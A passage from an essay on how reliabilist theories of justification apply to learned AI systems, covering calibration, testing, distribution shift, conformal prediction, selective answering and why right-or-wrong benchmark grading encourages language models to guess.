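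A rule that counts only similar cases also has to fix how far "similar" extends. Suppose the reader got 12 of the 20 test images most like the user's photograph right (60%), and 188 of the 200 most like it (94%). With the threshold at 90%, her belief is unjustified on the smaller range and justified on the larger one. The choice between a broad and a narrow type becomes a choice between a large and a small neighbourhood. Someone still has to choose the size, but this is some progress, because a rule for distance applies to every case in advance and nobody can adjust it to save a favourite verdict.

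The case of 2 times 2 shows that the range can't be tiny. For a person who adds, any neighbourhood that includes 2 times 3 and 3 times 3 contains more errors than successes, so he is unjustified on the local account, as Lyons also holds. The local account can differ from Lyons's view of the birdwatcher, because she may be reliable about ducks and similar birds for a good reason.

### Athena and Fortuna

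The philosophers David Henderson and Terence Horgan devised two cases against measuring reliability locally. They take Goldman's example of a countryside full of fake barn fronts and add that every yellow building there is a real barn. Athena has long experience of barns, but the fakes repeatedly deceive her. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, a yellow one, and now believes that any yellow building is a barn. Fortuna is usually right in this region and Athena is usually wrong, but only Athena seems justified. Henderson and Horgan conclude that a process must be reliable across a wide range of possible worlds to justify a belief.

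The condition about luck rules out Fortuna. Nothing in her one day's experience suited her method to this region, so her success there is an accident. The restriction on contents also counts against her, because barns of other colours are similar cases and she misses them.

Athena is a harder case. If the region of fake barns is small, the neighbourhood of her belief extends beyond it to ordinary farms, and she remains justified. If the fakes fill the neighbourhood, she is unjustified, although nobody could blame her. A defender can accept this and argue that her way of identifying barns is bad in such a country. Most philosophers would still say that she is justified and only lacks knowledge.

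Lyons can say so more easily, because he measures her whole process of recognising things by their shape. She also uses it for silos, tractors and train stations, so the fake barns hardly affect its truth-ratio. When the local account counts only beliefs about barns, the fakes can lower the ratio much more. Knowing which inputs are similar also does not tell us how often Athena is right, because a barn front looks the same from the road whether or not there is a barn behind it. We have to know which surroundings to count as well as which views. Lyons treats the choice of surroundings as a separate problem from the choice of process type, and his theory leaves it open.

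### Normal circumstances

Peter Graham holds that a process should be reliable in normal circumstances, meaning those in which it acquired its function of producing true beliefs. Some birds recognise their own kind by beak colour. This works in the wild, where the ability evolved, and fails in a laboratory where scientists show the birds painted cardboard. Graham does not count the laboratory cases, so he considers the birds' perception reliable. He also uses this account to answer Henderson and Horgan, arguing that Athena's method of recognising barns works in normal conditions and that Fortuna's success is luck.

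A learned system gets its function from training, but we can't simply define its normal circumstances as those that resemble its training data, because the data may leave out situations that anyone would call normal. When researchers put a few strips of black and white tape on a stop sign, a vision system took it for a speed limit sign. We would blame the system or its data for this rather than call the street abnormal. The designers' intentions are no better as a guide. If they set the standard, designers could make a system unreliable by intending it for too much, and users would be unjustified in relying on abilities that nobody had planned, such as the range of language tasks that GPT-3 turned out to handle. We also can't simply use the everyday sense of "normal", because the faces that the gender classifiers got wrong were normal.

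The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view similar to Graham's but stricter, on which a reliable process would never produce a false belief in normal conditions. This view is close to the Stoic account as Frede reads it, and it runs the same risk of defining "normal" as whatever conditions exclude mistakes.

These objections are strong, but some of them also apply to the local account, which relies on training to explain why a system's success is no accident. If only training on similar cases can explain this, GPT-3's unplanned successes look accidental, and users who relied on them were unjustified after all. If something weaker is enough, no one has yet developed an account of what it is.

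### Calibration in many groups at once

Computer scientists have met a version of this problem in their work on confidence. The uniform version of the image reader, which gives 0.923 every time, is calibrated over all images and badly wrong about the rare ones. A stricter requirement, called multicalibration, is that a system be calibrated within every group of a chosen collection. For each group *g* in the collection and each confidence *b* that the system gives to members of *g*, the condition is

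|(share of those answers that are right) − *b*| ≤ *α*

where *α* is a small permitted gap. Groups may overlap, so one photograph can count as rare, as taken at night and as showing a bird.

The sorting version of the reader, which gives 0.97 to common images and 0.50 to rare ones, is multicalibrated for the collection "all, common, rare". Suppose half of the 100 rare images were taken by day and half at night, and the reader got 40 of the day images right but only 10 of the night images. If we add "rare by day" and "rare at night" to the collection, the sorting version is no longer multicalibrated, because its 0.50 is 30 points too low for the rare day images and 30 points too high for the rare night images.

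Engineers can correct this step by step. They look for a group and a confidence where the gap is larger than *α*, replace that confidence with the true share for those answers, and look again. The process eventually ends, even though a correction for one group may widen the gap in another, because each correction lowers the Brier score on the data by the square of the gap times the corrected answers' share of the total. Changing 0.50 to 0.80 by day and 0.20 at night lowers the reader's score from 0.051 to 0.042. If engineers correct only sets of answers that make up at least a share *s* of the data, each correction lowers the score by more than *sα*², and the score can't fall below zero. So there can be at most 1/(*sα*²) corrections, however many groups the collection contains.

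A multicalibrated system can still be more accurate for some groups than for others. A gender classifier could satisfy multicalibration by giving a confidence of 0.99 for one group and 0.65 for another, but the user would at least have a warning. If she accepts only answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more, her truth-ratio will be at least about 90% in every group of the collection where she accepts any. A reliabilist who borrowed the idea could require a belief to pass the threshold under every process type in a collection, and would no longer have to find the one relevant type.

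But then he has to choose the collection. The uniform version passes if the collection contains only the group of all images. But a collection of every possible group includes the group of images that the reader gets wrong, so to pass, the reader would have to give those a confidence of 0 and all the others a confidence of 1. This is the same as Dutant and Olsson's result, with groups in place of types. Computer scientists avoid it by admitting only groups that a fairly simple program could pick out from the input. Like Salmon's rule, this normally excludes "the images that the reader gets wrong", because engineers would want to use any simple program that could pick those out.

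An irrelevant group does little harm here. Adding "photographs taken on a Wednesday" asks nothing new of a system that does equally well every day, although engineers need enough examples from each group to measure it. Leaving a group out is more serious. Suppose a classifier gives every face a confidence of 0.9 and, out of 100 faces in each group, gets these numbers right:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
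| Lighter-skinned | 82 | 98 |
| Darker-skinned | 98 | 82 |

The system is right about exactly 90% of men, of women, of lighter-skinned people and of darker-skinned people, so it is perfectly calibrated for all four groups. But its confidence is 8 points too high for darker-skinned women, and nobody will find this out unless the collection of groups being checked includes them as a separate group.

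No list of groups is certain to include the one that matters. The makers of the Covid detector that relied on the space above patients' shoulders could have checked its calibration for every age, both sexes and each hospital in their data. They would have had no reason to group patients by how they were standing until someone discovered that the system was using it.

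## What testing can show about a learned system

A system can be reliable even when nobody has good reason to think so. On Goldman's theory, a user who accepts labels from a reliable image reader has justified beliefs about her photographs even if nobody has tested the reader. Her belief that the reader is reliable needs separate support. A company deciding whether to release the reader, or a hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic program, is mainly concerned with the belief about reliability.

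### What 1,000 images can show

The image reader got 923 of its 1,000 test images right. Another 1,000 images from the same source would probably have given a slightly different number. If *p* is the share of right answers in a test and *n* is the number of cases, a standard approximation for the range of truth-ratios that fit the result is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The factor 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, which means that about 95% of the ranges calculated from many such tests would contain the true figure. For the image reader, the range is roughly 90.6% to 94.0%. For the rare images, with 50 right out of 100, it is about 40% to 60%. Grote and colleagues point out that such guarantees hold only before anyone draws the sample. The makers may already have an unrepresentative set of 1,000 images, and they could not tell this from the calculation.

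With the reliability threshold at 90%, the makers can claim, but only narrowly, that the reader passes. Suppose they had tested only 400 images and got 369 right, which is almost the same share. The range would then be 89.6% to 94.9%, and they could not have made the claim because the range extends below 90%, even though the reader would be no different. Near a threshold, then, whether people can justifiably claim that a system passes depends on how many cases they tested. Halving the range takes four times as many cases, and distinguishing a truth-ratio of 90.1% from one of 90% would take about 340,000.

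Small groups make this worse. In the earlier example, the reader correctly read 12 of the 20 test images most like the user's photograph. The formula gives a range of about 39% to 81%, so counting only closely similar cases leaves the user with very little evidence about them.

Some uses call for much lower error rates. If a system makes a mistake once in 1,000 cases, its chance of getting through *n* cases without one is 0.999^*n*, which falls to 5% at about 3,000. So to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.1%, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If they allow for one failure, they need about 4,700. Even a perfect record over 3,000 trials says little about rarer mistakes, because a system that fails once in 10,000 cases would achieve it about 74% of the time. (The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI agents.)

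Engineers can sometimes get a guarantee from the training examples themselves. Grote and colleagues explain that this works if the engineers search only a limited set of rules. Moving one data point hardly changes the best-fitting straight line but can greatly change the best-fitting curve from a more flexible family, so a good fit with a flexible curve is weaker evidence. Deep neural networks come from such a flexible set of rules that the theory gives no useful guarantee, so their makers depend on the test set.

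### When the cases change

All these figures assume that the test images and the users' images come from the same source in the same proportions. Distribution shift is any difference between the cases on which engineers trained or tested a system and those it handles in use. In the simplest kind, only the proportions change. If the image reader stays 97% right on common images and 50% right on rare ones, its overall truth-ratio drops below 90% once more than about 15% of the images are rare. That could easily happen if people mostly photograph birds they can't identify. Testing on a million images, one in ten of them rare, would not help, because it would only give a more exact figure for the wrong proportions.

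If the makers know the new mixture of cases, they can correct for it, unless accuracy changes within each kind of case, as may happen with a new camera. Grote and colleagues mention that the COVID-19 virus mutated until many of its early symptoms no longer predicted infection well.

People can also cause a shift by using the system. Durán discusses a neural network that predicted the risk to pneumonia patients and rated those with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was statistically accurate, but it reflected the particular care these patients received. If a hospital relied on it to send them home, they would lose that care and might no longer be at low risk. A test on past records would not expose the problem, because the prediction was right for the patients in those records.

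Durán's other example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. It sold well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark local doctors agreed with only a fraction of its recommendations. He concludes that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. The disagreement shows that American results were not enough to judge the program's reliability in other countries, though it does not by itself show that the program was wrong, since standards of treatment differ between countries.

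According to Grote and colleagues, engineers deal with shifts largely by trial and error. They test systems on data from elsewhere, draw on experts' knowledge of the field and keep retraining the systems. If engineers trained a very large model on most of the internet, it is also hard to tell whether a test question is new to the model, or which questions count as different from its training data.

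### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose that the image reader gives a confidence to every possible label for an image, and that these confidences add up to 1. The method then works as follows:

1. The makers choose how often they are willing to miss the right label, say 10% of the time.
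2. They collect 999 labelled images that played no part in training. For each one they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the confidence that the reader gave to the correct label.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and note the 900th. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new image, they return every label whose score is 0.85 or less, which means every label with a confidence of at least 0.15.

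If a clear photograph gets a confidence of 0.90 for "heron" and 0.06 for "egret", the user receives only "heron". If a photograph taken at dusk gets 0.40 for "bittern", 0.35 for "heron" and 0.20 for "egret", the user receives all three.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranking. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any place among the 1,000 scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, and whenever it is, the set contains the correct label. In general, with *n* labelled images and a permitted miss rate of *α*, the makers use as the cutoff the score in place (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, counting from the lowest. The guarantee holds even if the reader is inaccurate or its confidences are uncalibrated, but a poor reader produces long sets.

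In conformal prediction, coverage is the share of cases whose answer set contains the truth. The 90% is an average over all the images that users submit, so the answer sets could contain the right label for 95% of common images and only 45% of rare ones. It is also an average over the different samples of 999 images that the makers might have collected. For any one sample, coverage will usually be between about 88% and 92%. The makers can repeat the procedure separately for common and rare images and get the guarantee for each group, but they have to choose the groups in advance and find enough labelled images in each.

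A user would prefer a 90% guarantee for images exactly like hers. Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind without assumptions about how the cases are distributed. Her photograph almost certainly differs in some detail from all 999 labelled images, so as far as anyone can tell from them, photographs exactly like hers could all be of bitterns, or all of storks, or all of any other bird on the list of labels. To succeed 90% of the time in every one of these situations, a method must include each label in her set at least 90% of the time. If there are 200 labels, her set will contain at least 180 of them on average.

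The makers can do better by assuming that similar photographs usually have the same label. This is often sensible, but it again raises the question of which photographs are similar, and it is least safe for birds that look alike.

### The driver and her fuel gauge

Each of these methods needs correct answers from a source other than the system. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel showed why with a case about a driver whose fuel gauge is reliable, although she has no evidence that it is. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and believes that the tank is full. She combines the two beliefs and concludes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this for weeks, she infers that the gauge is reliable.

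Every step uses a process that a reliabilist should accept. She reads a dial, trusts a gauge that is in fact reliable, makes a simple deduction and generalises from many cases. Process reliabilism therefore seems to imply that her conclusion is justified. But she has never checked the tank in any other way, and she would have reached the same conclusion with a broken gauge.

The driver's evidence does not favour her conclusion that the gauge is reliable, since she would have the same evidence whether or not the gauge worked. The requirement that the evidence favour the belief therefore rules out her case, as it does Smith's in the widget factory. A reliabilist can instead assess her whole procedure, but this answer is incomplete. Anyone who checks a gauge only against itself will conclude that it is reliable, so the procedure is right exactly as often as gauges are reliable. Most fuel gauges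 are good, so the procedure may be right most of the time.

Testing a learned system against its own answers can hide its mistakes. The makers might use an earlier version of the image reader to label its test images, or ask a language model to grade its own answers. Any mistake the system makes both times will then count as correct. Such checks can still expose unreliability, because if a system gives two incompatible answers to one question, at least one is wrong. But agreement shows only that the system is consistent. A system's stated confidence is useful evidence only after people have compared it with independently known answers.

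### Computational reliabilism

Users often want to rely on a system in conditions that no test exactly matched, and some philosophers have looked for other kinds of evidence. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, proposed computational reliabilism, a version of Goldman's theory for computer simulations. Their starting point was an observation by the philosopher Paul Humphreys that a simulation goes through far more steps than any human being could check. If people had to check every step, they could never be justified in believing the result. Durán and Formanek answer that it is enough if the simulation is reliable, and they name four sources of reliability:

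- In verification and validation, researchers check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements of the world.
- In robustness analysis, they build several different models of the same thing and see whether the models give the same result.
- A history of successes and failures shows which methods have worked in the past.
- Experts contribute knowledge of the subject and of simulation.

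Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require researchers to have reasons for trusting these checks. For example, if a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated starts from random positions, its results can be trusted only if the random number generator works properly. This requirement would rule out the reasoning of Vogel's driver, who checks the gauge only against its own readings. But the reasons may need further reasons, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this regress ends.

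In his later work, Durán extends the theory to learned systems. His reliability indicators cover technical performance, how well an algorithm incorporates scientific knowledge, and whether the relevant community accepts the algorithm's results after debate and further experiments.

Durán argues that good performance is necessary but not sufficient. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. Durán says it was right about 95% of the time, but the score he cites, 0.954, is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen criminal above a randomly chosen non-criminal. He denies that anyone could be justified in believing its verdicts, because the network had no connection to any theory or evidence about the causes of crime. Someone who cares only about truth-ratios could also distrust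 it. The two sets of photographs might have differed in some way unrelated to crime, just as the chest X-rays of patients with and without Covid differed in ways unrelated to the disease, and then the score would not hold for new faces.

In practice, these indicators work as an open-ended checklist without a pass mark. Durán's definition contains a threshold, since a reliable algorithm must be right "most of the time", but the indicators don't show when an algorithm has reached it. He says that they come in degrees and that their importance depends on the context, but he gives no weights and no rule for when they conflict. Durán and Formanek likewise rank validation above expert opinion without measuring either. An ornithologist's approval of the image reader therefore counts in its favour, but the theory gives no way to decide whether it makes up for a test result of 89%.

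The indicators are more useful for judging whether a test result applies to new cases. Test photographs taken at a certain lake in summer may include too few egrets because the birds arrive in autumn. An ornithologist may know this, but no calculation from the photographs could show it.

### Objections and replies

Grote and colleagues doubt that computational reliabilism can do what it promises for learned systems. Verification depends on formal methods, and deep learning lacks the theory to support them. The indicators that rely on experts assume a field with settled standards, but learned systems often unsettle those standards. Judges, for instance, disagree about how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate of risk. Computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose the understanding of learned systems that it was supposed to provide. Grote and colleagues add that a good test result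 for a program does not show that doctors who use it make better decisions. Showing that would ideally take a randomised trial. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen also considers Durán and Formanek's account and reaches the conclusion stated in the title.

Alvarado's *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024) raises three problems: how the indicators' warrant transfers to an algorithm, whether anyone can establish an artefact's reliability while ignoring its internal features, and the fact that opacity also affects errors. Durán's chapter mentions these criticisms but doesn't answer them. On the first, he says only that indicators confer reliability through a familiar property, like the laws of optics and the skilled observers that make a microscope trustworthy. The comparison is incomplete, because the laws of optics explain why a microscope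 works, whereas a record of success shows only that a learned system has worked so far.

Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* replies to a different objection, from Humphreys. Humphreys argues that one serious error can be enough reason to stop judging an algorithm reliable, even if the error hardly changes the truth-ratio. The Ariane 5 rocket is an example. Its guidance software had worked on every flight of Ariane 4, but about 37 seconds into the new rocket's first flight, a number became too large for the space the program had set aside for it, and the rocket was lost.

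Durán's reply depends on whether the error is random. If it is, he counts it as bad luck and keeps his judgement. To find out, he would rerun the algorithm under similar conditions and see whether the error recurs. This works for a passing hardware fault but not for most mistakes of learned systems. The image reader would give the same wrong label every time. A language model that varies its answers might make a certain mistake in one run out of five. A second run would probably not repeat the mistake, even though the 20% error rate is a stable property of the model.

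If an error is systematic, Durán looks for the indicator that failed. Face recognition became unreliable when people wore masks during the pandemic, and he recommends suspending the judgement that it is reliable until the masks come off or engineers adapt the program. If the indicator was the wrong one, as he thinks accuracy was for the criminal faces, people should replace it when a better one becomes available.

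Sometimes nobody has thought of the indicator that would reveal an error. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, flagged a woman named Kathryn because it had counted her pets' prescriptions as hers. Durán would let experts debate and override such results, for example by checking her medical history. He accepts that doctors cannot do this for every output and would reserve it for critical cases. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* builds on computational reliabilism to examine what people must do before they act on such a result. Checking Kathryn's history would have caught the error, but only if her doctor had already suspected that the score might be wrong.

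## When to accept an answer and when to withhold

A doctor who sees a patient's NarxCare score has to decide whether to rely on it or check the patient's history first. The decision depends on how much harm a wrong score would do and how much work it takes to check, as well as how often the scores are right.

### The cost of a wrong answer

Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs *c* points, and withholding the answer is worth 0. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected value of giving it is *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*. This is better than withholding when

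*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

Pettigrew's rule for outright belief has the same form, but here the losses come from acting on the answer. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, one mistake cancels nine right answers and the threshold is 0.9. The table shows the image reader's average score per image over its 1,000 test images, with unlabelled images counting as 0.

| Cost of a wrong label | Threshold | Labelling every image | Labelling only common images |
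|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| 49 | 0.98 | −2.85 | −0.45 |

If a wrong label loses 1 point, labeling the rare images makes no difference, because the reader's 50 right and 50 wrong labels cancel out. If a wrong label loses 9 points, labeling the rare images gains 50 points and loses 450, so the reader does much better by skipping them. If a wrong label loses 49 points, labeling even the common images loses points overall, and the reader would do best to label nothing.

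The rule requires an estimate of *p* for each image, and the three versions of the image reader produce different estimates. Suppose each version gives a label only when its confidence is above the threshold.

| Version | Confidence | Score if a mistake costs 9 | Score if a mistake costs 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.923 for all | 0.23 | 0 |
| Sorting | 0.97 common, 0.50 rare | 0.63 | 0.36 |
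| Overconfident | 0.97 for all | 0.23 | −0.54 |

With a penalty of 19 for a wrong label, the threshold is 0.95. The uniform version then labels nothing. Its calibration prevents a loss, but it gains nothing because its confidence doesn't distinguish the images it reads well from the others. The overconfident version labels everything and loses heavily. Only the sorting version gains, because its confidence is calibrated and differs between the two kinds of image.

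The decision therefore combines a graded estimate, based on the evidence about the image, with an all-or-nothing threshold, based on how serious a mistake would be. Two users can agree that a label has a 97% chance of being right, while one accepts it for a photo album and the other rejects it for a legal dispute over a protected species. Carneades similarly advised people to check more carefully in important matters, but his grades had no numbers to weigh against the harm of a mistake.

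If withholding is worth *v* rather than 0, the threshold becomes (*c* + *v*)/(1 + *c*). Suppose a mistake loses 9 points and an ornithologist who is always right will identify any bird for a fee worth 0.2 points. Withholding is then worth 0.8, the threshold rises to 0.98, and the user should send even her common images to the ornithologist. If nobody else can help and having no answer loses 2 points, the threshold falls to 0.7.

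### Trading coverage for accuracy

Engineers call a system that answers some cases and declines others a selective predictor. C. K. Chow gave the classic analysis for pattern-recognition systems in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). If the probability of each possible answer is known, the best policy is to give the most probable answer when its probability is above a fixed threshold and to reject the case otherwise. Raising the threshold reduces mistakes but increases rejections.

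In selective prediction, unlike conformal prediction, coverage means the share of cases that the system answers. Suppose a finer version of the image reader gives a confidence of 0.99 to 600 of the common images, of which it gets 594 right, and 0.93 to the other 300, of which it gets 279 right. Its user can then choose among three policies:

| Images labelled | Coverage | Accuracy on labelled images |
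|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 92.3% |
| Confidence of at least 0.93 | 90% | 97% |
| Confidence of at least 0.99 | 60% | 99% |

If each mistake subtracts 19 from the score, the last policy averages 0.48 per image, compared with 0.36 for labelling all the common images. The gain comes entirely from discrimination, since a reader that withheld 40% of its labels at random would still get about 92.3% of the rest right.

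Accuracy on the answered cases can be misleading without the coverage, because a system can reach very high accuracy by answering only the easiest questions. The Stoic sage is the extreme case if the Academics were right, since she makes no mistakes but never assents to anything. Coverage can also hide who goes without an answer. If a policy has 90% coverage and the missing tenth consists of all the rare images, people who mostly photograph rare birds get almost nothing from the reader.

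### Epistemic classifiers

Chow's rule needs trustworthy probabilities, and neural networks can be highly confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, therefore proposed a different test for when a network should answer. They borrowed it from the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. They treated the network's answer as its belief and looked for a justification in the training examples closest to the new input. An "epistemic classifier" adds one of three verdicts to each answer:

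- "I know" means that all the nearby training examples have the same label as the network's answer.
- "I may know" means that some nearby examples have that label and others have different ones.
- "I don't know" means that there are no nearby examples, or that none of them has that label.

The method looks for neighbours both among the inputs and in the network's intermediate calculations, where two photographs may be close even if their pixels differ. If any chosen stage yields no neighbours, the method answers "I don't know". Otherwise it pools the labels from all the stages, so a single conflicting neighbour at one stage reduces "I know" to "I may know".

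Engineers have to choose the radius within which examples count as neighbours. Every verdict is "I don't know" if the radius is so small that no input has neighbours, and "I may know" if it is so large that every input has neighbours of all kinds. Virani and colleagues choose a radius in between that gives the largest share of "I know" verdicts. Engineers could instead use a fixed number of nearest examples, however far away they are, but then even a very strange input has neighbours, and the method may fail to detect that it is strange.

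Separating "I may know" from "I don't know" is useful because the two call for different responses. A photograph that resembles both herons and egrets may need a closer look at the bill, while one that resembles nothing in the training data may show a bird that the makers never included. A user who saw only a confidence of 0.5 could not tell which problem she had.

Despite the method's name, an answer marked "I know" can be false, because Virani and colleagues drop the requirement of truth, which nobody can check when the system is in use. Suppose again that nearly all the wading birds among reeds in the training set were herons. A new photograph of an egret among reeds may then have only heron photographs near it, in which case the method will mark the wrong label "heron" as "I know". The method also takes no account of what is at stake, so a user with a lot to lose still has to decide whether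 "I know" is good enough.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Language models often give an answer when they would do better to withhold one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking a model for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations.

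Part of the explanation is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues show, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, therefore says that hallucinations are not inevitable, although some questions will always be unanswerable.

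Kalai and colleagues argue that grading works against this lesson. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This is the cost rule with *c* set to 0. The threshold is then 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If two models have the same knowledge, but one answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will rank higher. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading. The tenth, WildBench, may give "I don't know" a lower mark than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

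Kalai and colleagues propose that each question tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is the cost rule solved for *c*, so a target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3 and 0.9 gives 9. Penalties for wrong answers are familiar from school examinations, but telling the model the penalty is new. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model will do best under some penalties and a bold one under others, but if the instructions state it, a single model can do best under all of them by adjusting how often it answers. They call this ability behavioural calibration, and researchers can test for it without asking the model for a confidence figure. They also want established benchmarks to adopt the targets, because a separate test for hallucinations would have little influence if the main rankings still rewarded guessing.

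Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, by giving four models 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a check in which a model answers twice, compares its answers and withholds if they are inconsistent. The table gives the results when the questions did not mention a penalty.

| Model | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Score at a cost of 1 without check | Score at a cost of 1 with check |
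|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised its score when mistakes were penalized, so a company that cared about accuracy rankings would have a reason not to use it. Stating the scoring rule also helped, even without the check. When the questions gave a threshold of 0.5, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

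The models still didn't withhold answers often enough. They answered less often as the stated threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 9, a negative score means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right.

Two smaller models show that accuracy alone can hide large differences in error rates. On the same questions, o4-mini was right 20.6% of the time and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, but o4-mini was wrong 76.8% of the time and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because it withheld most of its answers. When the instructions said that mistakes carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed more and was right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's original answers were still wrong more often than right, so both models would have scored below zero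 if a wrong answer lost as many points as a right answer earned. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty. A model that responds well to an explicit threshold may still misjudge how much a mistake matters to someone who just asks a question.

Training can reward honest confidence instead. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method in which a model gives both an answer and a confidence, and its reward combines a right-or-wrong score with a Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome. The paper reports that both accuracy and calibration improved. If the Brier score is subtracted from the right-or-wrong score, a model that honestly states a confidence of *p* has an expected reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This is never negative, so the model isn't penalized on average for offering a poor guess with low confidence. Such training improves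 the confidence estimate, but someone still has to set the threshold below which users don't see the answer.

There is also evidence that models use their confidence to decide when to withhold an answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) recorded four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with an added option to abstain. The earlier confidence predicted which questions a model would decline, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the alternatives they tested. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, boosting the internal activity associated with confidence made the model abstain less, and suppressing it made the model abstain more. The models also used their confidence to follow different thresholds set in the instructions.

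To find the activity to alter in Gemma, Kumaran and colleagues compared questions on which the model strongly preferred giving an answer over abstaining with questions on which that preference was weak. The intervention may therefore have changed the model's inclination to abstain as well as its confidence in the answer. Still, the results fit those of Kalai and colleagues. Models seem able to compare their confidence with a threshold, but if that confidence is too high, they will answer too often, however clearly the instructions state the threshold.

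### Whether stakes change what a person knows

Under the cost rule, stakes affect what someone should do. Some philosophers think stakes also affect what someone knows, a view called pragmatic encroachment. Purists reject this view and hold that knowledge depends only on factors connected with the truth, such as a person's evidence and the reliability of its source.

The standard examples are the bank cases, which Keith DeRose introduced in 1992 and Jason Stanley later developed. In Michael Schmidt and Heinrich Blatt's version, from *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, a driver plans to deposit a cheque on a Friday but sees long queues at the bank. She remembers that it opens on Saturdays, so she goes home, and the bank does open the next day. Failing to deposit the cheque would mean a small fine in the first case and disaster in the second. Many people are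 inclined to say that the driver knows the bank will be open in the first case but not in the second, although her evidence is the same in both.

Defenders of encroachment don't rely only on this inclination. They also offer an argument from the link between knowledge and action:

1. If a person knows something, she may rely on it in deciding what to do.
2. The driver with a lot at stake may not rely on the bank's being open, because she ought to check.
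3. She therefore doesn't know that it will be open.

If the driver with little at stake does know, the stakes must make the difference. The way people criticise one another supports the first premise. If the second driver went home without checking, a friend might well protest, "But you didn't know it would be open!"

Purists usually reject that premise. Jessica Brown describes a surgeon who examined a patient in the morning but ought to check the notes before removing a kidney, because a mistake would be terrible. It still seems natural to say that she knows which kidney to remove. Purists also point out that encroachment lets people gain knowledge in strange ways. If someone cancelled the second driver's debt while she was on her way home, she would come to know that the bank opens on Saturday without learning anything about the bank.

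The bank cases have other explanations too. DeRose used them to argue that the standard for using the word "know" is higher in some conversations than in others, which is a claim about the speaker's words, not the driver's stakes. Or the second driver may become less confident when she thinks about the disaster, and so no longer believe outright that the bank will be open.

The cost rule gives purists a further reply. The two drivers have the same probability of being right but different stakes, which fully explains why only one of them should check. This doesn't prove that knowledge is independent of stakes, since a defender of encroachment can accept the rule and say that "knows" means "has a probability high enough to act on". But that meaning would be awkward for a learned system whose answers go to thousands of people. Two users could get the same label, based on the same evidence, and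 the one with the photo album would know it was right while the one with the legal dispute would not. If the system reports a probability, each user can apply her own threshold.

### Inductive risk

An older argument about science bears on that advice. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this judgement depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that scientists therefore cannot avoid value judgements. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Unlike pragmatic encroachment, Rudner's argument is about when to accept a claim, so a purist about knowledge can agree with it.

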